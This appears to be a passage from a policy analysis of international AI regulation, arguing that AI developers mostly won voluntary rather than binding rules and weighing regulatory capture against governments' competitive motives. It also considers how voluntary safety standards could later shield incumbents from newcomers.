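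Developers have had more success asking for lighter or voluntary rules. They obtained a more flexible code in Europe and promises without legal force in Washington and Paris. The main exception is the EU's binding duties for general-purpose models, which large developers and three important governments resisted. So far, developers have mostly avoided binding rules, and where industry influence caused this, it would be an example of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

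It is hard to tell how much industry caused the weakness of international AI rules. Competing governments have their own strong reason to avoid strict rules, because each fears that its developers will fall behind. This explanation and the capture explanation both predict weak rules when developers want them, but their predictions differ when a leading developer asks for strict ones. Anthropic asked for a slower pace and for evaluators inside every frontier company, and the American government gave it a voluntary accord. That suggests the government's own preferences mattered more, although Anthropic is only one company and others may have asked for less in private.

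Voluntary commitments that help companies avoid regulation could also come to protect them from competitors. The companies that signed the White House accord are to write safety standards together, and the accord allows for governments to make its measures law. If legislators later adopted those standards unchanged, newcomers would have to meet requirements that incumbents had designed around their own practices. The incumbents might then have good reason to defend binding rules, as established firms defended environmental laws they had once opposed.
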